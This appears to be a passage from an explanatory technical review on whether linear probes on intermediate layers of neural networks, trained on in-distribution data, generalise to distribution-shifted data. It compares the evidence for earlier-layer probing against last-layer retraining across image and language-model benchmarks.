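# Can a probe on an intermediate layer, trained only on in-distribution data, work on shifted data?

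## Probes, layers and shifted data: what the question asks

A deep neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. An image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with one score per class, while a language model starts from text and ends with one score for each word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers train the network by adjusting its internal parameters, called weights, until the final scores are right on a large set of examples, but they do not specify what the lists in the middle should contain.

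A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes the numbers at a single layer of a trained network and predicts something from them, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or whether a sentence is true. Data from the same source as the probe's training examples are called in-distribution (ID). Data from a source that differs, say in noise, style or subject, are called shifted or out-of-distribution (OOD). A probe that works well on ID data may fail on shifted data. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and about whether a probe on an earlier layer holds up better than one on the last. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because researchers use the term "OOD generalisation" for experiments that measure different things.

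### Reading a network at one layer

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, write a network with L layers as a composition of functions, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1. Running an input x through the first l functions gives the representation at layer l, r_l(x), a vector of d_l numbers. The final function, f_L, is a linear classifier. Its input, the output of layer L−1, is called the last-layer features or the penultimate layer. An intermediate layer is any layer before the penultimate one.

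A linear probe on layer l computes

W_l r_l(x) + b_l

where W_l is a matrix with one row per class and b_l holds one number per class. The result is a score for each class, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Only W_l and b_l change. The network stays frozen, meaning that all its own weights keep their values. For a yes-or-no question a single row of weights is enough. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit such probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each representation, so each of their probes amounts to 4,096 weights.

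Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a way to look inside neural networks, which had a reputation as black boxes. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points at once without altering it. They also used probes to diagnose a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, in which a connection bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

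In their best-known experiment, Alain and Bengio took ResNet-50, an image classifier already trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet, and fitted a probe at each of 17 points in the network, using more ImageNet photographs. The error on held-out photographs fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.77 about halfway up and 0.31 at the deepest point, rising only once along the way, by one percentage point. A layer cannot add information about its input, so an early layer holds at least as much information about the label as a late one, but the later layers put it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio point out that training directly pushes only the last layer toward linear separability, and that any separability in the earlier layers is a by-product.

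Every photograph in that experiment came from ImageNet, so the result ranks the layers for ID data but not for shifted data. It still made the last layer the natural place to attach a classifier. That default matters more now than it did in 2016, because large pretrained models are commonly used as frozen feature extractors, and a linear probe is the standard test of their features (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*).

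### Five kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X). A shift can change how common each input is, P(X), or which label goes with it, P(Y | X).

A shift can change the link between input and label. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of handwritten digits called Colored MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label on a random quarter of the images. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. Colour here is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, much worse than guessing.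 The best rule that ignores colour would score 75% on both.

Some shifts change only the proportions of groups in the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The training and test sets contain the same four combinations of bird type and background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, which leaves just 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

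One way to shift data is to add noise. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts, at five strengths each to ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The corrupted version of CIFAR-10 is called CIFAR-10-C. Under the benchmark's rules, networks should not train on these corruptions. Fitting a probe on corrupted images breaks the spirit of that rule, even if the underlying network was not trained on any.

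ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), changes the style of the images. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery and origami. A strawberry is still labelled as a strawberry, but the image no longer has the texture and colour of a photograph.

For language models, the shift is usually to new subject matter. Poulis and colleagues take a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and apply it to equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", which are also labelled true or false. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a smaller shift, to new questions within the same domain, from a larger one between domains, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on 13 of 14 topics and tests it on the remaining one,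 repeating this for each topic.

### Worst-group accuracy and AUROC

Average accuracy can hide a failure, because it depends on the mix of groups in the test data. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and researchers often use hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious cue. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), an ordinary CelebA classifier is 95.3% accurate on the training mix of groups, 81.2% on an equal mix, and 44.9% on its worst group.

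That last number is the worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy as long as the groups themselves stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a method that had slightly better worst-group accuracy than competing methods on the original data, but whose performance dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

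Work on language models more often uses AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a change that moves them all together. In this example, a fixed cut-off at 0.5 sorts three of the four statements correctly. If a shift lowered every score by 0.5, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but all four statements would fall below the cut-off and be classed as false.

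A probe can get shifted data almost perfectly backwards, which gives an AUROC near 0. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on plain statements about cities, then tested each one on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). They reported results for all layers rather than choosing one. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. On negated ones, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 because they scored true statements as false and false ones as true. Reversing the sign of such a probe's weights would make it nearly perfect on negated statements. So those layers did contain the information needed to tell true negated statements from false ones, even though the rule learned from plain statements failed on them.

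### Three protocols under one name

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds a less extreme version of the same gap. Linear probes still do well on each distribution when they are trained and tested on it, but they do worse when tested on a different distribution, especially where the language model's answers are long. Whether information is present and whether a decision rule transfers are separate questions that need separate experiments, but the literature conflates three protocols.

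| Protocol | Data that set the probe's weights | Data that choose the layer and settings | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-trained | Labelled shifted data | Usually shifted data | The layer contains the information in a form the probe can use | Whether a rule learned on ID data carries over |
| ID-trained, layer chosen on shifted data | ID data | Labelled shifted data | At least one layer supports a rule that carries over | Whether anyone could find that layer without shifted data |
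| Strict zero-shot transfer | ID data | ID data | The whole recipe works on the shift in the test | Whether it works on other shifts |

"Zero-shot transfer" can refer to either ID-trained protocol unless it is labelled "strict", so it is easily misread. Uselis and Oh test linear probes on shifted data, calling them intermediate layer classifiers. Their "few-shot" experiment is target-trained, and their "zero-shot" experiment is ID-trained but not strict. In the zero-shot experiment, they train the probe's weights on the network's original training set but use labelled shifted data to choose the layer, the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights. For CIFAR-10-C, they use half of the corrupted images to choose the layer and the other half to calculate the final score. The sets of restyled ImageNet pictures were too small to divide, so they chose the layer by its score on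 the test images themselves, which is called oracle selection.

Oracle selection also introduces a bias, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, while the last layer has only one score. Splitting the shifted data, as with CIFAR-10-C, removes this bias but still requires labelled shifted examples. Odonnat and colleagues train classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and test them on corrupted ones. They acknowledge the method's limits by calling the best location's advantage an "oracle gain", an upper bound that can't be computed without the test scores.

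Shifted data can also enter through the validation set. The Waterbirds training set is skewed, but Sagawa and colleagues gave the validation set the same balanced backgrounds as the test set, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if it were skewed too. Anyone who picks a layer on the Waterbirds validation set is therefore picking it on shifted data. Selecting by worst-group accuracy, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* still did, also requires a group label on every validation image, so someone has to know the spurious cue beforehand.

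Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, follow the strict protocol. Their probes are small non-linear networks that predict whether a language model's own answer to a question is correct. They trained the probes on the question set TriviaQA and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out TriviaQA questions. They then tested on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA, without changing the layer. For Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, they selected layer 14. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 on new TriviaQA questions, nearly as high on HaluEval at 0.74, but only 0.65 on PopQA.

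A bad score under the strict protocol is harder to interpret than a good one. The layer may lack the information, it may encode the information in a form that the ID-trained probe decodes incorrectly, or the ID data may have led to the wrong choice of layer. A target-trained probe on the same layer can test whether the information is missing, and ID-trained probes on all the other layers can test whether the choice of layer was wrong. Few papers run all three protocols on the same network and shift, which is one reason people can cite the same kind of experiment for opposing conclusions.

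### Three views

The first view is that a probe trained on in-distribution data often works better on shifted data if it uses features from an intermediate layer rather than the last layer, because the later layers specialise in the training data.

The second view is that the last layer's features already contain the information needed for the shifted data, so it is enough to refit only the final linear classifier on a small amount of suitable data. This is called last-layer retraining.

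The third view is that in-distribution data cannot settle the question at any layer, because they provide no basis for choosing the real feature over a spurious cue when both predict the same labels.

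## The view that earlier layers carry over

Uselis and Oh presented the fullest case for the first view at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They were responding to research on last-layer retraining. They suspect that the last layer's features are over-specialised to the training data, possibly because the network has memorised its few examples from rare groups. They argue that this affects earlier layers less.

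The zero-shot experiment is the bolder part of their case. If a probe trained only on in-distribution data works better on an earlier layer, then anyone with a network and its training data could make the network more robust by moving the classifier down a few layers, without training on shifted examples.

### Building an intermediate layer classifier

Uselis and Oh mostly start with networks that other people had trained and released. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used ResNet-50 networks, five for each dataset, from the researchers who had proposed last-layer retraining. This choice favors the rival view, since last-layer retraining had done well on those networks. For MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious cues at once, they used ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family.

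They divide each ResNet into eight layers. The first three are a convolution, a normalisation step and a pooling step. Layers 4 to 7 are four groups of residual blocks, which perform most of the network's computation. Layer 8 averages their output over all positions in the image to produce the last-layer features. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, each transformer block counts as a layer.

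Uselis and Oh train a separate linear probe on each layer. A convolutional layer outputs a grid with a list of numbers for each position in the image. They flatten this grid into one vector without averaging it. For a CIFAR-10 image in ResNet-18, the vector has 8,192 numbers at layer 5, 4,096 at layer 6, 2,048 at layer 7 and 512 at layer 8.

The probes train for 100 passes over the network's own training set. On Waterbirds, this set has a skewed mix of birds and backgrounds, and the probes train on it without group labels. Training minimizes the sum of the probes' cross-entropy losses, which has the same effect as training each probe alone because the probes share no weights.

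Uselis and Oh train nine probes per layer, one for each combination of three learning rates (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01) and three strengths of an ℓ1 penalty (0, 0.001 and 0.01). An ℓ1 penalty grows with the sum of the absolute values of the weights and pushes the less useful weights to zero.

To choose a layer, they compare the probes on labelled shifted data and keep the best one from layers 1 to 7. A ResNet has up to 63 candidates from its earlier layers, compared with nine from its last layer. They then discard everything above the chosen layer l. A new image passes through the first l layers and then the probe, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The shortened network also takes less compute to run.

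### Large gains when the mix of groups changes

The biggest improvements are on the three datasets where the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the gain from moving to an earlier layer as a share of the gain from retraining the last layer on shifted data.

| Dataset | Last layer, ID-trained | Best earlier layer, ID-trained | Last layer, retrained on shifted data | Share of the gap closed |
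|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 57% |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 80% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 45% |

The unmodified networks do worse than any of these probes on Waterbirds and CelebA, with worst-group accuracies of 74.9% and 46.9%. Refitting the last layer on the original training data adds 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 9.1 on CelebA. Uselis and Oh call this intriguing but don't explain it. The gain probably comes partly from their choosing the refitted classifier's learning rate and penalty on shifted data. The right baseline for the effect of depth is the refitted last layer rather than the unmodified network. Against that baseline, an earlier layer adds 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 26.0 on CelebA and 25.2 on MultiCelebA.

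However, "earlier" means different things on different datasets. On Waterbirds, layer 7 alone reaches 86.7%, which is nearly the whole gain. But layer 8 in these networks only averages the output of layer 7 over the positions in the image, with no learned weights between the two. A probe on layer 8 has to treat every position alike, while a probe on layer 7 can give less weight to some positions, such as the edges of the photograph, where there is more background. So the gain on Waterbirds may come from keeping information about position rather than from using less specialised features. The same doubt applies to the paper's more general finding that layer 7 consistently beats layer 8.

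On CelebA, a probe on layer 5 reaches 80.6%, almost 25 points above one on the last layer. This is better evidence that depth itself matters, because two groups of residual blocks separate layer 5 from the final average.

Earlier layers might also do better only because their flattened vectors give the probe more numbers to work with. Uselis and Oh tested this on CIFAR-10-C by compressing every layer's features to 512 numbers with principal component analysis. Layer 6 still did best, at 74.6%, against 69.9% for the last layer. But those probes were target-trained, so the test does not directly cover the ID-trained ones. It also leaves the question about position open, because the compressed vectors can still encode where in the image something is.

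Uselis and Oh also compare their method with two that retrain the whole network without group labels on the training images. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images that the first one misclassified. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) also trains twice. In the second round, it pulls together the representations of images that share a label but seem to differ in the spurious cue, based on the first network's predictions.

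On Waterbirds, the best earlier layer scores 87.1%, compared with 86.7% for JTT and 88.5% for CnC. On CelebA, the best earlier layer scores 82.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT and 88.8% for CnC. Uselis and Oh count this as a win over JTT, but the leads of 0.4 and 0.9 points are smaller than the uncertainties they report for their own scores (0.8 and 1.1), so it is closer to a tie. CnC is clearly better on CelebA. Still, matching JTT is impressive for a method that changes none of the network's weights.

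### How close it comes to retraining on shifted data

Uselis and Oh claim that ID-trained probes on earlier layers often approach the accuracy of last-layer retraining on shifted data. The claim holds fairly well on CelebA, where the earlier layer closes 80% of the gap but is still 6.6 points short. On Waterbirds it closes 57% and is 5.8 points short. On MultiCelebA, the hardest of the three, it closes 45% and is 30.4 points short, and the probe still misclassifies more than half of the worst group.

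The two methods also use the same pool of labelled shifted images. Last-layer retraining fits its weights to a balanced selection of them, while the earlier-layer method uses them only to choose among its candidates. With those images available, retraining the last layer would give a better classifier on all three datasets. Uselis and Oh say that their zero-shot gains depend on having held-out data for choosing the model. The earlier-layer method would be most valuable to someone who could choose a good layer without such data.

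### Colour and shape, layer by layer

Colored MNIST shows most clearly what happens at each depth, because both the real feature (the digit's shape) and the spurious cue (its colour) are known. Uselis and Oh train probes on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer of the same depth, using 2,000 images. In their test set, colour is unrelated to the label, so a classifier that relied on colour alone would score about 50%. This shift is milder than the one in the original Colored MNIST paper, where colour usually matched the wrong label.

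In both the ResNet and the transformer, accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data is highest at the last layer. On shifted data, ID-trained probes do best at layer 6 of the ResNet and layer 7 of the transformer. Uselis and Oh report a gain of 7 percentage points over the last layer. On their other datasets too, ID accuracy generally rises with depth, but accuracy on shifted data does not.

Target-trained probes peak at the same two layers as the ID-trained ones. This suggests that the layer where a linear probe can best read the digit's shape is also the layer where a probe trained on misleading data uses shape the most. This is important evidence for the first view because it links the information in a layer to the transfer of a rule learned there, but it comes from only two small networks on a toy dataset. Colour also predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even at the best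 layer, training still favours using colour.

### Smaller gains for noise and style

The effect is smaller when the shift is noise rather than a new mix of groups. Uselis and Oh trained probes on clean CIFAR images and tested them on images corrupted only at the strongest level. They ran a separate experiment for each type of corruption and used images with that corruption to choose the layer.

On CIFAR-10-C, the best earlier layer beats the last layer by 2 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the network. The networks include ResNets, DenseNets, GoogLeNet, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, a patch-based design without convolutions or attention. The vision transformer has the highest average accuracy, at 71%. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the gain is about 3 points for ResNet-18 and 1 point for the vision transformer. These gains are modest, but they appear in every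 network Uselis and Oh tested.

For changes of style, the probes trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The tests used four sets of unusual images:

- Silhouettes show only an object's outline, and the average gain is about 2 points.
- Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the gain is again about 2 points.
- ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The gain is 0.91 points.
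- ImageNet-R shows a gain of 0.34 points.

Uselis and Oh suggest that silhouettes and cue-conflict images benefit more because they force a classifier to rely on shape. That is plausible, but those two sets also have 16 classes, while the others have 200. All four results depend on oracle selection, so the tiny gain on ImageNet-R is weak evidence of any advantage.

Some of the contrast between 26 points on CelebA and 0.34 on ImageNet-R comes from the use of different metrics. The group datasets use worst-group accuracy, which can jump if a probe starts predicting a rare label more often. The noise and style results use average accuracy, which such a change would barely move. But the gap is probably too wide for the metrics to explain all of it. The large gains occur where the training data contain a strong spurious cue and the network has seen few examples that contradict it. The choice of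 layer makes little difference for a network trained on a broad set of photographs and tested on new styles.

### Tests by other researchers

The closest independent replication is the November 2026 study by Odonnat and colleagues. They took 15 general-purpose vision transformers, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes on the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images. They tested these probes on images with five types of corruption at three levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the best probe location outperformed the end of the network by a wider margin and moved to an earlier layer.

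This supports the first view in a different setting from the original. The networks are larger and were not trained specifically to classify CIFAR-10 images. Odonnat and colleagues also average the features over the whole image at every probe location, so an earlier layer cannot do better merely because it keeps information about position. They fix the penalty strength in advance, so only the probe location is left to choose.

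However, the advantage is an oracle gain, and the search covers more than the choice of layer. Odonnat and colleagues probe the outputs of eight steps in every transformer block, which gives 96 candidate locations in a 12-layer network and 320 in the 40-layer one. The baseline is one of the candidates, so the advantage cannot be negative. Part of it may come from choosing a better step within a block rather than an earlier block, and some of those steps also output longer vectors. The shift towards earlier layers is therefore more informative than the size of the gain.

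*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026), a shorter study, found that the later layers of an 86-million-parameter vision transformer do worse as the data move further from its training images. The study's probes were trained on the target data, so it does not test whether a rule learned on ID data carries over, and it does not count as a second repeat.

Another kind of test uses multi-exit networks, which have classifiers at several depths so that they can save computation by stopping early on easy images. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on clean CIFAR images, with six early exits placed between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation, then tested them on 15 types of corruption.

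Their first result assumes that each image leaves the network at the first exit that classifies it correctly, which requires knowing the correct label of every test image. Under this procedure, a multi-exit ResNet-56 is 80.1% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary ResNet-56. For VGG-16, another convolutional network, the figures are 80.3% and 70.4%. These gains seem to favour earlier layers strongly, but an image counts as a success if even one exit gets it right, so several classifiers that make different mistakes will always look good on this test. The procedure also raises ResNet-56's accuracy on clean images from 91.2% to 96.3%.

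Mehra and colleagues then tried three rules that do not need the labels. One stops when an exit is confident enough, another stops when several exits in a row agree, and the third depends on whether an exit gives similar training images the same prediction. They chose the thresholds on 5,000 held-out clean training images, which is close to the strict protocol. With these rules, most of the apparent advantage disappears, and the networks gain only about 1 percentage point on corrupted images over always using the last exit.

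The rules fail because an exit's confidence becomes a poor predictor of its accuracy when the images are corrupted. Some images leave before reaching an exit that would have classified them correctly, while others pass a correct exit and leave at a later one that is wrong. Stricter thresholds reduce the first error but increase the second, so adjusting them does not close the gap. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered versions of each image, makes the confidence more reliable and narrows the gap.

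Instead of freezing the network, Mehra and colleagues trained it together with the exits, which pushes the early layers to produce features that a classifier can use. This should help the early exits, so a gain of only 1 point is weak evidence for the first view. However, their stopping rules choose an exit for each image separately, which is harder than finding one layer that works well for a whole dataset.

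Two other studies of multi-exit networks are evidence against the first view. In *SAFE-KD* (2026), an ordinary multi-exit network has an error on CIFAR-10-C of 35.4 at its first exit and 22.1 at its last. The paper's training method lowers these to 30.2 and 20.9, but the last exit still does much better.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) tests a multi-exit ResNet-34 trained on photographs from DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in six styles. Its accuracy on clip art is 18.2% with 25% of the full network's computing budget, 28.9% with 50% and 36.0% with 75%. Going from 50% to 75% adds 7.1 points on clip art but only 2.7 on photographs, where accuracy rises from 76.3% to 78.9%. The extra depth helps more on the shifted data, the opposite of what one would expect if later layers mainly helped on the training distribution.

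These figures rule out a simple rule that earlier layers always transfer better. Transfer could still peak shortly before the end of the network, as it does on Colored MNIST, because the *SAFE-KD* comparison covers only the first and last exits and the DomainNet comparison stops at three-quarters of the computation.

None of these other studies tests a new mix of groups, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, so the strongest results for the first view come from a single paper. The independent evidence covers changes in noise and style, where the effect is smaller and less consistent.

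### From depth to geometry

Uselis and Oh later studied a related question with Dittadi in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026). They ask what a representation must look like for a linear classifier trained on only some combinations of familiar things to work on all of them. For example, a network may have been trained on many pictures of a cat on a person but none of a person on a cat.

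They prove a result for concepts with two possible values. Suppose the training set contains one combination of concept values, plus others that each differ from it in exactly one concept. If the concepts are bird type and background, the set could contain landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but no waterbirds on water. Suppose also that a classifier trained on any such set works on every combination, and gives the same probabilities whichever set it was trained on. Then, under standard training, the representation must be a sum of separate vectors, one for each concept, and the directions for different concepts must be at right angles.

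Such a structure would help because it can keep the background from affecting a linear classifier's score. If the representation of an image is u + v, where u depends only on the bird and v only on the background, a classifier with weights w gives it the score w·u + w·v. If w points along the difference between the two bird vectors, and that direction is perpendicular to the difference between the two background vectors, then changing the background doesn't change the score. The classifier will treat a waterbird the same way on land and on water, even if its training data included waterbirds on only one of them.

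Uselis and colleagues found this structure partly present in three families of widely used vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. The models that had more of it did better on unseen combinations. The theory deals with combinations that are missing from the training data. In Waterbirds the unusual combinations are rare but present, so the theory does not directly explain the earlier results.

Depth also doesn't appear in the theorem. A network could have the required geometry at an intermediate layer and lose it by the last one, which would explain how the first view could be true, or it could acquire the geometry only at the end. Measuring the geometry at every layer of the Waterbirds and CelebA networks would show which happens, and whether ID-trained probes transfer best at the layers where the geometry is strongest.

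## The view that the last layer is enough

On CelebA, fitting the last-layer probe to group-balanced images instead of the original training images raises worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points without changing the features. People who hold the second view conclude that the features already contained the necessary information and that the original classifier was the problem. A related argument is that fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network on a new task, damages features that were good to begin with. Neither argument is a reason to look at an earlier layer.

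### What the last-layer features contain

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) make the classic case for this view in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on three versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as the match increased. But when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, all three networks scored about 94%. Even the network trained only on matching backgrounds could recognise the birds, and it failed on ordinary images because it gave the background too much weight.

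Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the features on a five-class version of Colored MNIST. When colour matched the class in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer, fitted to group-balanced images, raised it to 77.3%. A network trained without the colour cue reached 94.5%, so some of the information about shape was missing or hard to read. In another test, each image had a simple digit above a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, even a new classifier could not reliably tell the cars from the trucks. The features are therefore not always good enough, especially when the cue is perfect and much simpler than the real feature.

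### Last-layer retraining step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It has six steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze the network, discard its final classifier and compute the last-layer features of a second set of labelled examples.
3. Balance this second set by keeping every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. This requires a group label for each example.
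4. Rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then fit a new linear classifier with an ℓ1 penalty.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty by fitting on half of the validation set and comparing worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the whole set.
6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The penalty matters because Waterbirds provides only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy is 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

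In the main version, the second set comes from the validation data, so the new classifier is a target-trained probe. Its accuracy measures what a linear classifier can extract from the frozen network, as *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) notes.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for this version and two variants. MultiNLI and CivilComments are text datasets. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the spurious cue. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious cue is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

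| Data used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Balanced validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Balanced subset of the training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Balanced subset of the training data, with minority groups left out when training the network | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

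The gains come with a drop in accuracy on the training mix of groups, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the background and gender cues help on that mix.

The variant that reuses the training data needs group labels for every training example it might select and for the validation data used to choose its settings, so it is less close to zero-shot transfer than it looks. It also does worse than the main version. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the network has already fitted its few minority examples, so their features differ from those of new examples from the same groups. The last row of the table supports this, since the CelebA result rises from 80.7% to 89.0% when the minority groups are left out of the network's training and used only to refit the last layer.

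Kirichenko and colleagues also tried retraining more of the network on the balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer gave 93.1%, the last residual block 90.7% and the whole network 35.6%. This shows that a few hundred images are too few to train many layers from scratch. It is weak evidence about whether a linear probe would work better on an earlier layer, since training a probe doesn't change the network's layers.

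### Why balance matters more than retraining

Some later researchers found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data were as skewed as the training data. That would support the second view, since no one would need group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this on the same four datasets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Held-out examples would not collapse in this way, so they would be better data for training the new classifier. But the researchers found no collapse within the usual length of training.

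Their data instead pointed to group balance. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but did much better when the held-out set was more balanced. Hill and colleagues conclude that two methods that retrain without group labels also work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. One equalises the classes. The other, automatic feature reweighting, multiplies the weight of each example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.9. The network's errors come disproportionately from the minority groups, so those groups gain influence.

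Kirichenko and colleagues fitted last layers to balanced subsets of the training images and got scores 10.8 points higher on Waterbirds and 24.7 points higher on CelebA than Uselis and Oh got by fitting last layers to the unbalanced training set. Moving to an earlier layer without balancing added 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 26.0 on CelebA. The fitting procedures differ, so the comparison is rough and small differences mean little, but balancing the data and moving to an earlier layer seem to fix much the same problem on these two datasets.

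Balancing does not remove the problem entirely. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data as well. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious cues.

### Does ordinary training already learn enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, made a broader version of the claim. They studied domain generalisation, where a network is trained on several sources of data, such as different styles of image, and then tested on a new one. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a new last layer on examples from both the training domains and the test domain. They call this "cheating" because domain generalisation does not allow training on data from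 the test domain, though they used separate examples for the final score.

The cheating classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15%. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, but was about 5% behind on a few. The same kind of classifier did not reliably do well on the pretrained features before fine-tuning, so having many features to choose from cannot explain the result. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ordinary training may already learn good enough features, and that the harder problem is finding a robust linear classifier to put on top of them.

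They then tried to find such a classifier using only data from the training domains. Their method, DARE, whitens the features of each training domain separately, rescaling and rotating them so that each has a variance of 1 and none is correlated with another. DARE then fits one linear classifier to all the whitened domains, with a constraint that keeps each domain's average features from affecting the prediction. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' whitening transformations.

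On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, DARE beat an ordinary last-layer classifier by 2.9 to 3.4 points in every style, though these gains are much smaller than the gains from cheating. On one domain of another dataset, VLCS, DARE did worse than the ordinary classifier, at 62.5% compared with 66.1%. Rosenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that if a kind of variation never appears in the training domains, nothing in the data shows how to handle it, and no better algorithm could fix this.

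### Linear probes compared with fine-tuning

The best evidence that a last-layer probe can work on shifted data without being trained on it comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They adapted networks pretrained on large, broad image datasets to new tasks in two ways. Linear probing trained only a new classifier on the frozen last-layer features, while full fine-tuning trained the classifier and all the network's other weights together.

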